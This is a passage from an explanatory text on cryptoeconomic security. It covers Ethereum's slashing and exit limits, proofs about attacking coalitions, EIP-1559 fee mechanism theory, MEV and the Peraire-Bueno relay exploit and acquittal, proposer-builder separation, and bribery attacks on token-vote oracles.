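Casper's rules meet the first requirement. For the second, Budish and colleagues started from Tendermint, an existing protocol with two rounds of voting per decision, and showed that two rounds do not guarantee prompt delivery of the evidence but three do. To meet the third, honest validators run a separate agreement procedure that starts a new chain without the culprits' stake. The protocol uses two time limits. In normal operation it works at the network's usual speed, in seconds or less. After an attack it allows days or weeks, so people have time to contact one another by other means if the network fails.

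The limit is two thirds because the protocol must keep running when some validators are silent. If it can continue with a third of the stake missing, validators with the other two thirds can make decisions on their own, and an attacker who controls that much needs no honest votes. A designer can raise the limit, but this makes the protocol easier to halt. If a decision took 80% of the votes, the protocol could punish attackers who held nearly 80% of the stake, but validators with a fifth of the stake could halt it by refusing to vote.

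These results explain several features of Ethereum, including the limit on how fast validators can leave. Buterin and Griffith proposed locking deposits for about four months after a validator stops voting. The Electra rules instead cap exits at 256 ETH per epoch, or 57,600 ETH a day. A small validator can exit quickly when there is no queue, but a third of the stake would need more than eight months, which leaves plenty of time for evidence of cheating to circulate. However, the proof does not cover Ethereum, which lacks the third round of voting.

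Ethereum also has an inactivity leak, which gradually reduces the stake of absent validators if the chain has finalised nothing for more than four epochs. The leak gives validators a reason to stay online, as the positive result requires, and lets the chain recover after a mass failure. But it also weakens Casper's guarantee. If a long outage splits the validators into equal halves, each half's version of the ledger reduces the other half's stake. Once that stake has halved, the validators still voting on that ledger hold two thirds of what remains and can finalise blocks alone. Both halves do this, so two conflicting ledgers become final without any slashable vote. Buterin and Griffith recommend that each validator then keep to whichever final checkpoint it saw first.

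The evidence also has to be genuine. Anyone who could forge a validator's signature could frame her by producing two conflicting votes. This possibility became less remote in December 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. Buterin wrote that the signature scheme Ethereum's validators use was "no longer comfortably safe" (Halvorsen 2026, *Buterin*). The companies had not published the details, so he was relying on unverified rumours. He also said that Ethereum had reworked its plans towards a different type of cryptography. ETH was trading near $1,435 by then, so a third of the stake was worth about $21 billion, compared with $39 billion at the 1 October price. A penalty fixed in coins deters less when the coin is worth less, unless the possible gain from an attack also falls.

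### Too late to slash

The guarantee of Budish and colleagues holds only for attackers with up to two thirds of the stake, and it assumes the attacker's coalition already exists. Defenders of slashing reply that such a coalition would never form. A validator needs accomplices to double-spend, and without slashing she could look for them at no cost by signing two conflicting blocks and seeing who followed. Slashing makes those signatures evidence against her, and she has to produce them before she knows whether anyone will join.

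Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, proved that validators can find one another without taking this risk. Their scheme uses a public smart contract:

1. Each willing validator registers by signing a statement of intent. This is not a vote for any block, so it is not evidence of double signing.
2. At a deadline, the contract adds up the voting weight of those who registered. If the total is below a set threshold, the contract announces that the attack is off, and everyone continues to follow the protocol.
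3. If the total reaches the threshold, the members sign two conflicting blocks and finalise both. They then keep every slashing transaction out of the chain until they have withdrawn their stake.

The last step works because the offenders decide which penalties get into final blocks. Chung and Liu-Zhang contrast this with an ordinary loan, where the bank seizes the collateral and the borrower has no say.

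The required size, which they call the monopoly threshold, is the smallest share of the voting weight at which any coalition can use only ordinary protocol actions both to finalise any two conflicting blocks and to decide which transactions get into final blocks. In a protocol where a block needs two thirds of the votes, a coalition needs about two thirds to do this unaided. The two results are therefore consistent, because the attack becomes possible at roughly the coalition size where the guarantee of Budish and colleagues stops applying.

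In the model, every validator is either honest, and never registers, or rational. A rational validator gains ε if an attack she has joined succeeds. She loses her stake, sᵢ, if the protocol slashes her or if she fails to withdraw in time. Her payoff is

uᵢ = ε · 1[attack succeeds] − sᵢ · 1[slashed or stake not recovered],

where 1[...] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The theorem states that following the scheme is an ex post Nash equilibrium. This means that no rational validator could do better by acting differently on her own, even if she knew exactly which of the others were rational.

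In an example with 100 validators, each stakes 32 coins, an attack needs 67 of them, and each participant gains only 0.01 coins if it succeeds. If 60 are rational, all 60 register, the contract calls off the attack, and nobody gains or loses. No single validator could do better by deviating, because she could not bring the total to 67. If 70 are rational, the attack succeeds and each of them gains 0.01 coins. A validator who stayed honest would gain nothing, and the other 69 would still go ahead. Even a stake of 32 million coins would deter this attack no better than a stake of 32, because no member of the coalition ever loses their stake.

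Honest play is also an equilibrium, because a validator gains nothing by registering if all the others refuse. The theorem refutes the claim that slashing makes it irrational for validators to look for accomplices, but it does not show that they will attack.

### Paying members to inform

One countermeasure is to reward coalition members for reporting one another. Ethereum already pays 1/4,096 of the offender's balance for evidence, but the whole reward goes to the validator whose block includes it. Edgington explains that a separate reward for whoever found the evidence would be pointless, because the block's producer could copy the report.

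Chung and Liu-Zhang's answer is to make each member post a deposit with the contract, which she forfeits if the protocol slashes anyone in the coalition. Let bⱼ be the largest reward available for reporting validator j. The coalition remains stable if each member's deposit Dᵢ satisfies

Dᵢ ≥ Σ bⱼ, summed over all validators j other than i.

An informer can then never collect more than she forfeits. If the reward in the example is half a coin per offender, a deposit of 49.5 coins is enough. When the coalition has more votes than it needs, it can also keep an informer's evidence out of the chain, so she receives no reward.

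The condition is hard to meet on a network with many small validators. At Ethereum's present reward, each coalition member would have to deposit nearly 10,700 ETH. If every validator held 32 ETH and acted independently, covering all of them would take about 120 times as much ETH as exists. A hundred large operators could meet the condition with about 1.1 million ETH in total, or 2.4% of the stake. Rewards for informers could still make a coalition of many small stakers impractical, but they offer much less protection if a few companies run most of the validators. Even with small stakers, the protection is uncertain because the theorem's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so a coalition might succeed with smaller deposits.

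A protocol could also punish validators for registering. To prevent this, Chung and Liu-Zhang describe a version for validators of equal weight in which members enrol through new, anonymous accounts. If the protocol never accepts evidence against an honest validator, it cannot punish anyone for such an account, because the account might belong to somebody else. Each account requires a deposit of at least 2ε, and each validator can reclaim only one deposit, so nobody profits by opening several accounts to make the coalition look larger than it is.

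### What the coalition model leaves out

Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealised. It requires more voting power than creating conflicting ledgers does, and it assumes that the coalition's members can complete their withdrawals on time. That would be difficult on Ethereum, where two thirds of the stake would need about 17 months to leave at the exit limit of 57,600 ETH a day. The coalition would have to keep the slashing evidence out of both versions of the ledger for all that time, while every user could see what it was doing.

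The model also assumes that honest validators never register. In practice, an opponent of the attack could register, wait for the others to sign conflicting blocks, and then refuse to help them. If enough opponents did this, the others would fall short of the threshold after producing evidence against themselves. The deposits would make this expensive, but a large exchange or a foundation with money tied up in Ethereum might think it worthwhile.

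The most important omission is the price of the coin. If an attack lowered the price by 10%, a validator with 32 ETH would lose the equivalent of 3.2 ETH, far more than the tiny gains for which the theorem still holds. In the example with 70 willing validators, however, the attack goes ahead whether or not any one of them joins, so each takes that loss either way and still gets slightly more by joining. With exactly 67, any member could stop the attack by dropping out, and would want to. As with bribes, a fall in price restrains only those who can decide the outcome. It therefore undermines the claim that any gain, however small, is enough, but does not restore the claim that security grows in proportion to the stake.

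### Forking away from the attackers

Chung and Liu-Zhang limit their result to penalties the protocol imposes automatically. They accept that social slashing, where people outside the protocol impose the penalty, may be the only effective response once a coalition has reached the threshold. The usual proposal is that users and the remaining honest validators install software that rejects the attackers' branch and continues on another one without the attackers' stake. Buterin and Griffith already relied on this in 2017. They had no exact procedure for recovering from a majority that suppressed evidence, so they assumed that honest validators would start a minority branch by hand and that the market would prefer it.

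Social slashing is more selective than changing Bitcoin's puzzle, which would ruin honest miners along with the attacker. Stake is recorded on the ledger under each validator's key, so a new branch can remove only the attackers' coins.

The hardest part of penalising cheating is agreeing on what happened. Anyone can verify double signing from two conflicting signatures, but no signature proves that validators deliberately excluded a transaction from the chain. Buterin and Griffith concede that users may disagree about whether evidence arrived in time, because they receive messages at different times. An attacker who suppressed other people's transactions without double-signing could blame the network.

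People also need time to decide. In 2016 most Ethereum users adopted an altered ledger to undo a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. They took about a month to do so, which was possible only because the fund's rules prevented the thief from withdrawing the money sooner. A minority objected to rewriting the ledger for any reason and kept the old chain, which became Ethereum Classic. Ethereum's exit queue would provide a similar delay for most of an attacking coalition's stake. The delay would not help an exchange that had already paid out dollars for a deposit that later vanished. Some attackers would also get through the queue early and sell their coins. A new branch would then have to either take those coins from the buyers or cancel everyone's transactions since the attack.

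Many validators hold stake for customers, who would lose their coins because of the operator's decision. The largest exchanges and staking companies would also have great influence over which branch survived, since users need somewhere to trade, and some of those companies might belong to the coalition. Monero's checkpoint plan met a similar objection. A community that has once deleted attackers' stake can also come under pressure, for example from a government, to delete the stake of people who have broken no protocol rule.

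## Ethereum's fee auction and the profit from ordering transactions

Slashing punishes a validator who signs two conflicting blocks, but Ethereum's rules let the producer of each block choose which transactions to include and in what order. Producers can profit from this choice because users pay to get into a block, and because a producer who sees their trades in advance can trade around them. Miners produced the blocks before the merge, and validators do now, with one proposing a block every 12 seconds. The incentives within a single block are much the same for both.

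### Bidding for space

Ethereum measures the work a transaction requires in units of gas. A simple payment uses 21,000 units. In 2020 a block held at most 12.5 million units, enough for about 600 such payments. Users competed for this space by offering a price per unit. A user who offered 100 gwei (100 billionths of an ETH) per unit paid 0.0021 ETH for a simple payment. The block's producer picked the highest offers and kept the money. This was a first-price auction, because users paid what they had offered.

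Such an auction gives producers no reason to cheat, but users have to guess how much to bid. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, Roughgarden (2020) imagines a block with room for one transaction and a user who values inclusion at 10. Everyone else bids three quarters of what inclusion is worth to them. If the highest value among her rivals is also 10, she should bid 7.51, but if it is 8, a bid of 6.01 is enough. She doesn't know that value, so she may overpay or miss the block.

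A second-price auction would remove the guesswork from bidding if someone trustworthy ran it. On a blockchain, the price has to come from a bid inside the block, because the protocol has no record of the bids left out. Suppose a block has room for three transactions, each winner pays the lowest included bid, and the bids are 10, 8 and 3. An honest block producer collects 3 × 3 = 9. If he replaces the lowest bid with a fake bid of 8, which costs him nothing because he pays it to himself, the two real winners pay 8 each and he collects 16.

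He could earn even more by colluding with the third user. If she raises her bid from 3 to 8, all three users pay 8 and he collects 24. He then privately refunds her 6, so he keeps 18 and she pays a net 2 for a transaction worth 3 to her. Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, point out that such deals are easy to arrange because users know who the large producers are.

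### The base fee

On 5 August 2021 Ethereum replaced its first-price auction with a scheme called EIP-1559, named after its proposal number. The protocol now calculates each block's minimum price per unit of gas, the base fee, from the preceding blocks, so nothing in the block itself can change it. Users pay the base fee on every transaction, and the protocol burns, or destroys, those coins. Users also offer a tip, which goes to the block's producer.

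The protocol needs some measure of demand to set the base fee, but it sees only the transactions that got in. EIP-1559 therefore lets blocks grow to twice a target size and treats their size as the signal. If r is the base fee of the latest block and s its size, the next base fee is

r × [1 + (1/8) × (s − target)/target].

A full block raises the base fee by 12.5%, and an empty block lowers it by 12.5%.

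Each user sets a tip and a cap on the total price. With a base fee of 100 gwei, a user with a tip of 4 and a cap of 200 pays 104. The protocol burns 100 and the producer gets 4. A user with a tip of 10 and a cap of 105 pays 105, so the producer gets only 5.

Roughgarden expected this to bring easier bidding, less variation in fees and shorter delays for some users, but little change in average fees. It does not make Ethereum cheap, because any fee scheme has to exclude some users when more people want space than a block can hold.

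### Roughgarden's three tests

Roughgarden set three tests for a fee mechanism, all confined to a single block:

- **Truthful users.** There is an obvious bid, based only on what inclusion is worth to the user, and it is the best one as long as the others also bid in the obvious way.
- **Truthful producers.** A producer who cares only about his net income from this block does best by filling it as the designers intended and adding no fake transactions.
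- **No profitable side agreement.** The producer and the users cannot do better as a group through a private deal than they could by bidding openly.

EIP-1559 always passes the test for producers, because a fake transaction cannot raise the price others pay and the producer must burn the base fee on it.

As long as everyone willing to pay the base fee fits into the block, the scheme works like a posted price. Users then do best with the obvious strategy of setting the cap at their true value and the tip at the producer's cost of including a transaction. Suppose the base fee is 30 and that cost is 1. A user who values inclusion at 50 pays 31 and gains 19. A higher tip would only cost her more, and a lower one would leave her out. A user who values inclusion at 20 stays out, and would lose 11 by getting in.

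The posted price fails when demand jumps faster than the base fee can rise. In Roughgarden's example, the base fee is 33.33 gwei when demand at that price suddenly rises from 12.5 million units of gas to about 29 million, with a maximum block size of 25 million. The base fee then climbs by an eighth per block, to 37.5, 42.18, 47.46, 53.39 and finally 60.06, when the block again has room for everyone willing to pay it. Until then, for five blocks or about a minute, users have to outbid one another with tips, as in a first-price auction. Such spikes tend to come when speed matters most, as in the market crash of March 2020, when congestion disrupted the liquidation auctions of the lending system MakerDAO.

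Fixing the tip in the protocol would solve this problem and create another. Users would always have an obvious bid, but during a spike the producer could not tell from the bids who valued the space most, and the keenest users would offer him money privately. Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, compares this "tipless" version with the one Ethereum adopted:

| Mechanism | Truthful users | Truthful producers | No profitable side agreement |
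|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | No | Yes | Yes |
| EIP-1559 | Except in demand spikes | Yes | Yes |
| Tipless version | Yes | Yes | Except in demand spikes |

### Why the protocol burns the money

The posted price depends on burning the base fee, though burning may look like a separate policy to support the coin's price by shrinking its supply. Suppose the base fee is 100 and the producer keeps it. A user willing to pay only 60 should stay out, but she can bid 100 on the blockchain and get 40 back in private. The producer gains 60 by including her, so he agrees. Other users can make similar deals, and the base fee no longer sets the price. If the protocol burned the 100, the producer would have to pay the refund from his own money.

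Burning only part of the base fee would change its level but not prevent private refunds. Roughgarden calculates that if the protocol burned half, the base fee would settle at twice its former level, and private refunds would return some of the unburned half to users.

The amount burned also must not depend on the bids. Suppose Ethereum had kept the first-price auction and burned half of each payment. Users could then bid zero on the blockchain and privately send the producer three quarters of their usual bid. They would save 25%, the producer would earn 50% more, and the protocol would burn nothing.

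The protocol does not have to destroy the coins as long as it keeps them from the block's own producer. It could divide them among the producers of later blocks, which would pass the same tests. But if all the money went to the next producer, a block with very high fees would tempt a rival to replace the next block with his own and take the money, much as uneven fees tempt Bitcoin miners to withhold blocks. Roughgarden suggests spreading the money over something like a thousand blocks. The choice is partly political, because burning favours people who hold ETH while spreading favours those who produce blocks.

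Producers who look beyond the current block have another way to get around the base fee. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) notes that the proofs assume short-sighted miners. A cartel of all producers could publish empty blocks until the base fee was close to zero, then keep it there by making every block exactly the target size, leaving users to compete through tips. Starting from 100 gwei, 35 empty blocks would bring the base fee below 1 gwei. Roughgarden considered such a cartel fragile, because each member would earn more by filling its own blocks with paying transactions while the others held back. This argument is reasonable for a cartel of many small producers, but weaker when a few large ones produce most of the blocks.

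### The limit when blocks are full

EIP-1559 fails one of the three tests when demand spikes, and the tipless version fails another. Chung and Shi proved that no useful design can pass all three, using a stricter form of the third test in which a producer and a single user must be unable to gain together even at other users' expense. If blocks have a maximum size, the only mechanism that passes this test and makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy never confirms any transaction and pays the producer nothing, and this remains true even if mechanisms can select transactions at random.

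*Transaction Fee Mining and Mechanism Design* (Tang and Zhang, 2023) outlines the proof in two steps. The first shows that the producer cannot earn anything from fees. If the price is fixed at 4 and the producer keeps it, a user who values inclusion at 3.99 should stay out. But if she bids 4, she loses 0.01 and the producer gains 4, so they can split the profit.

In the general argument, a user's bid rises from zero in tiny steps of size δ. Each step can be treated as an overbid of δ by a user whose true value is the lower amount. If the mechanism is truthful, she loses at most δ times the increase in her chance of getting in. The producer cannot gain more than she loses, or the two would have a profitable deal. Over all the steps her chance rises by at most 1, so the producer's income rises by at most δ, which can be as small as we like. His income is therefore the same as if she had bid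 zero. Repeating this for every user shows that his income is the same as if everyone had bid zero, in which case nobody would pay anything.

The other step uses the limit on block space. Suppose the protocol burns the price of 4, and two users who each value inclusion at 10 compete for the only place in the block. The user left out can offer the producer 1 to be included instead. The producer earned nothing from the original choice and so accepts, and the producer and that user together gain 6. Drawing lots does not prevent this, since each user would still pay to be certain of winning. Raising the price with demand also fails. If one user bids 10, another bids 9, and the winner must burn 9, the winner and the producer can gain by pretending the lower bid never arrived.

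The theorem does not affect how EIP-1559 ordinarily performs, because users don't compete for space when a block can fit everyone willing to pay the base fee. It matters when demand spikes and blocks can't fit everyone, and the designer has to choose which guarantee to give up in those periods.

Chung and Shi also questioned the tests' assumption that a fake or inflated bid costs nothing if it does not get into the current block. On Bitcoin, for instance, a sender cannot withdraw such a bid, and a later producer may include it and collect the fee. If cheating carries even a fraction γ of its worst possible cost, a "burning second-price auction" can pass all the tests. It confirms a random selection of the eligible bids, and the number of transactions it confirms approaches zero as γ does. This approach is less convincing for Ethereum, where a transaction may be able to specify a block after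 which it is no longer valid. In *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Wu, Shi and Chung (2023) found another way to let producers earn fees, by assuming that enough users bid honestly whatever the incentives.

### Profit from the order of trades

All of these results treat fees as the producer's only income from transactions. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian et al., 2019) had already described another source of income on decentralised exchanges, which are smart contracts that let anyone swap one coin for another. Pending transactions are visible to the whole network, so trading bots could spot a profitable trade, copy it and offer a higher fee to get in first. Rival bots would then outbid each other repeatedly within seconds. The producer decides which trade goes first, and he can also make the trade himself.

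The researchers called this profit miner extractable value. It is now usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV, and means whatever a block producer can make by choosing, inserting and ordering transactions. The researchers also warned that a block containing enough MEV could tempt a miner to replace recent blocks and take the profit.

A common way to extract it is the sandwich trade. Many decentralised exchanges hold a reserve of each coin and set prices so that the product of the two reserves stays constant. Suppose a pool holds $20 million in a dollar-linked coin and 10,000 ETH, which puts the price at $2,000. A user sends an order to buy ETH with $200,000. On her own she would receive 99.01 ETH, and she accepts up to 1% less in case the price moves. An attacker who sees the order buys just before her and sells just after:

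| Trade | Dollars in the pool afterwards | ETH in the pool afterwards | What the trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker buys with $100,000 | 20,100,000 | 9,950.25 | 49.75 ETH |
| User buys with $200,000 | 20,300,000 | 9,852.22 | 98.03 ETH |
| Attacker sells 49.75 ETH | 20,198,005 | 9,901.97 | $101,995 |

The attacker makes $1,995, and the user gets almost exactly 1% less ETH than she would have without the attack. A trading fee of 0.3% would reduce the profit by about $600. The attack works only if the three trades happen in this order, and only the producer can guarantee that order.

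### Producers with a stake in the contents

MEV changes which block a producer prefers, so EIP-1559 loses its guarantees even in quiet periods. Suppose a user has found a price difference between two exchanges that is worth 20 to her, and the base fee is 4. The producer could earn 5 by leaving her transaction out and making a similar trade himself. The small standard tip will not get her transaction included. If she offers everything above the base fee, she tips 16 when just over 5 would have been enough. Her best bid depends on the producer's private plans, so she has to guess, as in a first-price auction. In the tipless version she cannot offer the producer more than the 5 he would earn, so he leaves her out and makes the trade.

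Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers*, proved that no redesign of the fees can solve this. They call a producer "active" if he places his own value on each possible block and chooses the one that maximises that value plus his net fees. With active producers, no mechanism can both make truthful bidding a dominant strategy for users and make the intended block the producer's best choice, unless users never pay anything. This is worse than Chung and Shi's result in one respect, because it holds even without collusion. The paper presents the theorem as a guide to where progress is still possible, such as changing who builds the block so that its proposer again cares only about payment.

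### Builders, relays and blind signatures

Finding MEV takes fast software and expert traders. If every validator had to do it, large staking companies would earn higher returns than people staking at home and would gradually control a growing share of the stake. Ethereum developers therefore favour proposer-builder separation. Specialised companies called builders assemble complete blocks and bid to have theirs used. The validator whose turn it is, the proposer, only has to pick the highest bid.

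The difficulty is that neither side can trust the other. A proposer who saw a block's contents could copy the profitable trades into a block of her own and pay the builder nothing. A builder could promise a large payment and deliver an invalid block, or none. In 2022 the research company Flashbots introduced MEV-Boost, open-source software that puts a go-between called a relay in the middle. A sale works as follows:

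1. Builders send complete blocks to the relay, each with a bid.
2. The relay shows the proposer only the bid and the block's header, a short summary that commits to the contents without revealing them.
3. The proposer signs the header of the best block. If she later signs a different block for the same turn, the two signatures are grounds for slashing.
4. The relay releases the contents.

Most validators now use MEV-Boost. In the sandwich example, competing builders might offer most of the $1,995 profit to an ordinary validator, who would not need to know how to make the trade. The user still loses her 1%. Separation spreads MEV among validators but does not reduce it, and it adds an intermediary, the relay, that the protocol does not choose or supervise. Builders have to trust the relay with their trades, and proposers have to trust it to check the blocks.

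### Eight bait transactions

In April 2023 two brothers who ran an Ethereum validator, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, exploited a bug in the relay to target sandwich bots. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the scheme from the court's opinion. When their validator's turn came, the brothers sent out eight transactions that looked profitable to sandwich, all purchases of thinly traded coins that would push up the price. The bots prepared to buy the coins first and sell them at the higher price afterwards, and a builder packed the trades into a block.

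The validator then signed a header with two fields set to zero. The Ultrasound relay did not check those fields and handed over the block's contents. Ethereum could not accept a block with such a header, so the relay's version was rejected and the brothers had time to publish their own. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own purchases with sales. The bots had paid high prices for coins that nobody else wanted. In one case presented by prosecutors at the trial, a bot swapped $2.3 million for coins worth $8.25. The brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds.

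The bots had relied on an understanding with the builder that their buying and selling trades would stay together, but no protocol rule enforced it. Slashing did not deter the validator either. The protocol slashed the validator for signing two blocks, but the immediate penalty at the time was 1 ETH, and even the full stake of 32 ETH was worth less than $60,000. In terms of the compliance inequality, detection was certain, but the gain was still more than 400 times the largest possible penalty. Ethereum's designers had set that penalty with conflicting ledgers in mind, and MEV gave validators a different reason to sign two blocks.

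### Can doing what the code permits be fraud?

US prosecutors tried to supply the missing penalty by charging the brothers with wire fraud and money laundering in May 2024, in the first federal prosecution of its kind. The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Mistrial declared for MIT-educated brothers accused of $25 million cryptocurrency heist* (2025). She acquitted them of all charges on 16 November 2026, and there will be no retrial.

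Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, roughly a false statement that could influence the person who receives it. The most obvious candidate was the header with the false fields. Clarke found that these "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay's software never checked them. She accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost but did not consider that enough. She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The laundering charge depended on the fraud charge, so it failed too.

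The prosecution had also relied on what industry lawyers call the "honest validator" theory, under which anyone who runs a validator implicitly promises to behave as the protocol intends. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, told the court that the brothers had broken no existing rule and that prosecutors were inventing one after the fact. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that Peter Van Valkenburgh of the advocacy group Coin Center feared the theory would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators". The objection has some weight, because a selfish miner also departs from what researchers call honest behaviour but does not lie to anyone.

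The other side also has a case. Builders released their trades to the relay only because they expected a signed header to commit the proposer to that block, and the brothers' plan depended on that expectation. The court's reasoning also oddly implies that a program is harder to defraud the less it checks. If the relay had checked the fields, the false header would have been capable of deceiving it, but the scheme would have failed.

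Clarke's ruling does not make such schemes legal. As quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she said the question was only whether the evidence could support these convictions, not whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". Other courts are free to disagree, but the decision fits an earlier one that Clarke cited, concerning Avraham Eisenberg, who exploited the trading platform Mango Markets in 2022. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that a court overturned his fraud conviction because prosecutors had not established a material misrepresentation. The court overturned his commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place.

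In both cases, then, exploiting what the code allowed was fraud only if it involved a lie that mattered to someone. A court might decide differently if a platform's terms of use forbade manipulation, since breaking an explicit promise is closer to deception. Designers of open protocols without such terms would be unwise to rely on fraud law to make up for a penalty that is too small. The risk of prosecution still deters some people, since few would choose to spend two and a half years under indictment, even for $25 million.

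### Moving the auction into the protocol

Separating proposers from builders has let validators stake profitably without being skilled at building blocks, but block building itself has become very concentrated. Yang, Nayak and Zhang reported in *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (2024) that two builders produced more than 85% of Ethereum's blocks. A builder who wins more often attracts more private orders from traders, which let it bid more for the next block. Hundreds of thousands of validators take turns proposing blocks, but a few companies decide what most blocks contain and could delay a transaction they disliked.

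Ethereum's developers plan to replace the relay's role in the sale with protocol rules. *Checkpoint #6* (Nixo, 2025) reports that they chose this change, called "enshrined" proposer-builder separation, as one of two main features of the Glamsterdam upgrade. Builders will lock up coins and sign their bids. The proposer will include the winning bid in her block, and the builder will then publish the contents separately. The protocol will take the payment from the builder's locked coins even if the contents never appear, so the proposer will not need a relay to guarantee it. The builder can wait to reveal any trades until other validators have seen and voted for the proposer's block, and those validators would reject a malformed header like the one the brothers used.

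Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure company, explains that this design makes relays optional. It also gives a block's contents about nine seconds to travel across the network instead of two, which allows larger blocks.

The upgrade is late. Ethereum's official page *Glamsterdam* had listed 27 October 2026 for its activation on Hoodi, a public test network, with activation on the main network expected by the end of the year. On 26 November developers moved the Hoodi date to 15 December and left the main network date open, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). Until the upgrade reaches the main network, the sale of most blocks still depends on relays.

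Two builders can still win most of the auctions under the new rules, which set how a builder pays but leave its advantages in place. The rules also create a new incentive to withhold blocks. A builder will have several seconds between committing to a block and revealing it, and prices can move in that time. If it has bid $100 and its own trades in the block now stand to lose $1,000, it will do better to forfeit the $100 and withhold the block. Everyone else whose transaction was in the block will then have to wait for the next one. This is most likely to happen when prices are moving fast, which is also when users most need their transactions to go through.

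## Token votes that can be bribed or bought

A smart contract that pays out on an election result needs an oracle, a system that reports outside facts to contracts, because the result isn't recorded on the blockchain. Some oracles have token holders vote on what happened, so that users need not trust a single reporter. Many projects also let token holders vote on how to spend shared funds and when to change the software. An outsider can sway either kind of vote by buying tokens or bribing the people who hold them.

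### Paying voters to agree

An oracle can pay its voters for agreeing with one another. Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, based such a scheme on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea about how people coordinate when they cannot talk. Two prisoners in separate rooms receive the same list of eight numbers, and both go free if they choose the same one. Most people would choose 100,000 over 14,237 or 59,049, because it stands out and each prisoner expects the other to think so. Game theorists call such an answer a focal point. Buterin argued that when people report a fact, the truth is the focal point.

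To report the price of ETH in dollars, the scheme works as follows:

1. Each voter submits a hash of her price combined with her address. This commits her to an answer without revealing it, and nobody else can reuse the hash, because it contains her address.
2. In the next block she reveals the price, and the contract checks it against the hash.
3. The contract sorts all the prices and pays a fixed reward to everyone in the middle half of the list.

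A voter who expects the others to answer honestly earns the reward by doing the same. But voters would earn the same reward for any other answer that everyone expected, so honesty is only one of many equilibria. Anyone with more than half of the votes can set the result alone. Buterin also thought that voters with a financial stake in the price might skew their answers slightly, staying in the middle half while moving the median in their favour, and that others would follow if they expected this. He suggested rounding the price to two digits to leave less room for small adjustments.

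### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

In 2014, Buterin worried that someone with 1% of the votes could announce a false answer and offer a tiny payment to anyone who joined in. He considered this absurd in practice, because the voters would still have to abandon the truth together. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes a stronger attack, devised by Andrew Miller, in which no voter has to rely on the others. He uses the example of a yes-or-no question where everyone who votes with the majority receives a reward P.

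Suppose the true answer is no and P is $10. The attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes yes, but he will pay only if no wins. Each voter then faces these payoffs:

| | She votes no (true) | She votes yes (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote no | $10 | $11 from the attacker |
| Most others vote yes | $0 | $10 |

Voting yes pays her more than voting no, whichever way the majority votes. (If the others are tied and she casts the deciding vote, both answers pay $10.) Voting yes is therefore a dominant strategy, so yes wins and the attacker owes nothing. The extra dollar is the epsilon in the attack's name, and any smaller positive amount would also work. The attacker doesn't have to convince anyone that the attack will succeed, since a voter who is certain it will fail has the most to gain from voting yes.

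The attacker does need enough money to cover a failure. With 1,001 voters, the most he could owe is $5,500, for 500 losing yes votes. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a repair that raises this sum by making voters post deposits and taking more from the minority the closer the vote is. If each voter deposits $1,000 and loses all of it in a near tie, the attacker has to promise more than $1,010 per vote, and he needs over half a million dollars in reserve. The attack is still free if it works, but far fewer people could afford to make the promise.

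Buterin considered two other repairs and found both inadequate. In the first, a later round of voting would decide who deserved a reward in the current one, so an attacker would have to corrupt every future round as well. But if the attacker paid for one distant round, whatever its result, voters in all the earlier rounds would have a reason to side with him. In the second, voters would try to cheat the attacker by splitting 51 to 49 in favour of the truth, so that the truth would win and nearly half of them would collect the bribe. This fails because each voter earns more by always being among those who vote yes.

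*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* argues that even the plain scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribery, though it concedes that extra safeguards are probably better. Suppose someone who would be harmed by a false yes promises $11 to everyone who votes no, payable only if yes wins. Each voter now earns $11 by being in the minority and $10 by being in the majority, so neither answer is dominant. With equal offers, the result is close to a coin toss, and whichever briber loses the vote has to pay nearly half of the voters. The attack is therefore no longer free, but defending the true answer requires a sponsor with as much money as the attacker.

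### Promises that a contract will keep

This depends on voters believing the attacker's promise to pay. If "no" wins, the attacker has failed and would rather keep his money, so voters have little reason to trust a promise from an anonymous stranger. He could use his reputation or a trusted go-between, but a smart contract needs neither. He locks the money in the contract, which pays the losing voters even if he changes his mind.

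Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model this step. They draw a game as a tree in which each branching point is one player's decision. A player who posts a contract removes some of his own later options from the tree. In the bribery game, the attacker's last decision is whether to pay after losing the vote, and the contract removes the branch on which he refuses. Voters who reason backwards from the end can then count on the $11. A contract can also make a threat credible. In one example, the first player commits to a disastrous outcome for both unless the second accepts a small loss, and the second accepts it.

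With one contract, the game is equivalent to a model that the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg proposed in 1934, in which a leading firm commits to its move before its rival responds. With two, the terms of the first contract can depend on the second. An attacker who posts his contract first can therefore write it to punish voters who try to protect themselves by committing to honesty. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast way to compute what rational players would do with two contracts, provided that everyone can see all earlier moves. With unlimited contracts the problem is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. A designer is therefore unlikely to be able to check that voters would stay honest whatever contracts were posted.

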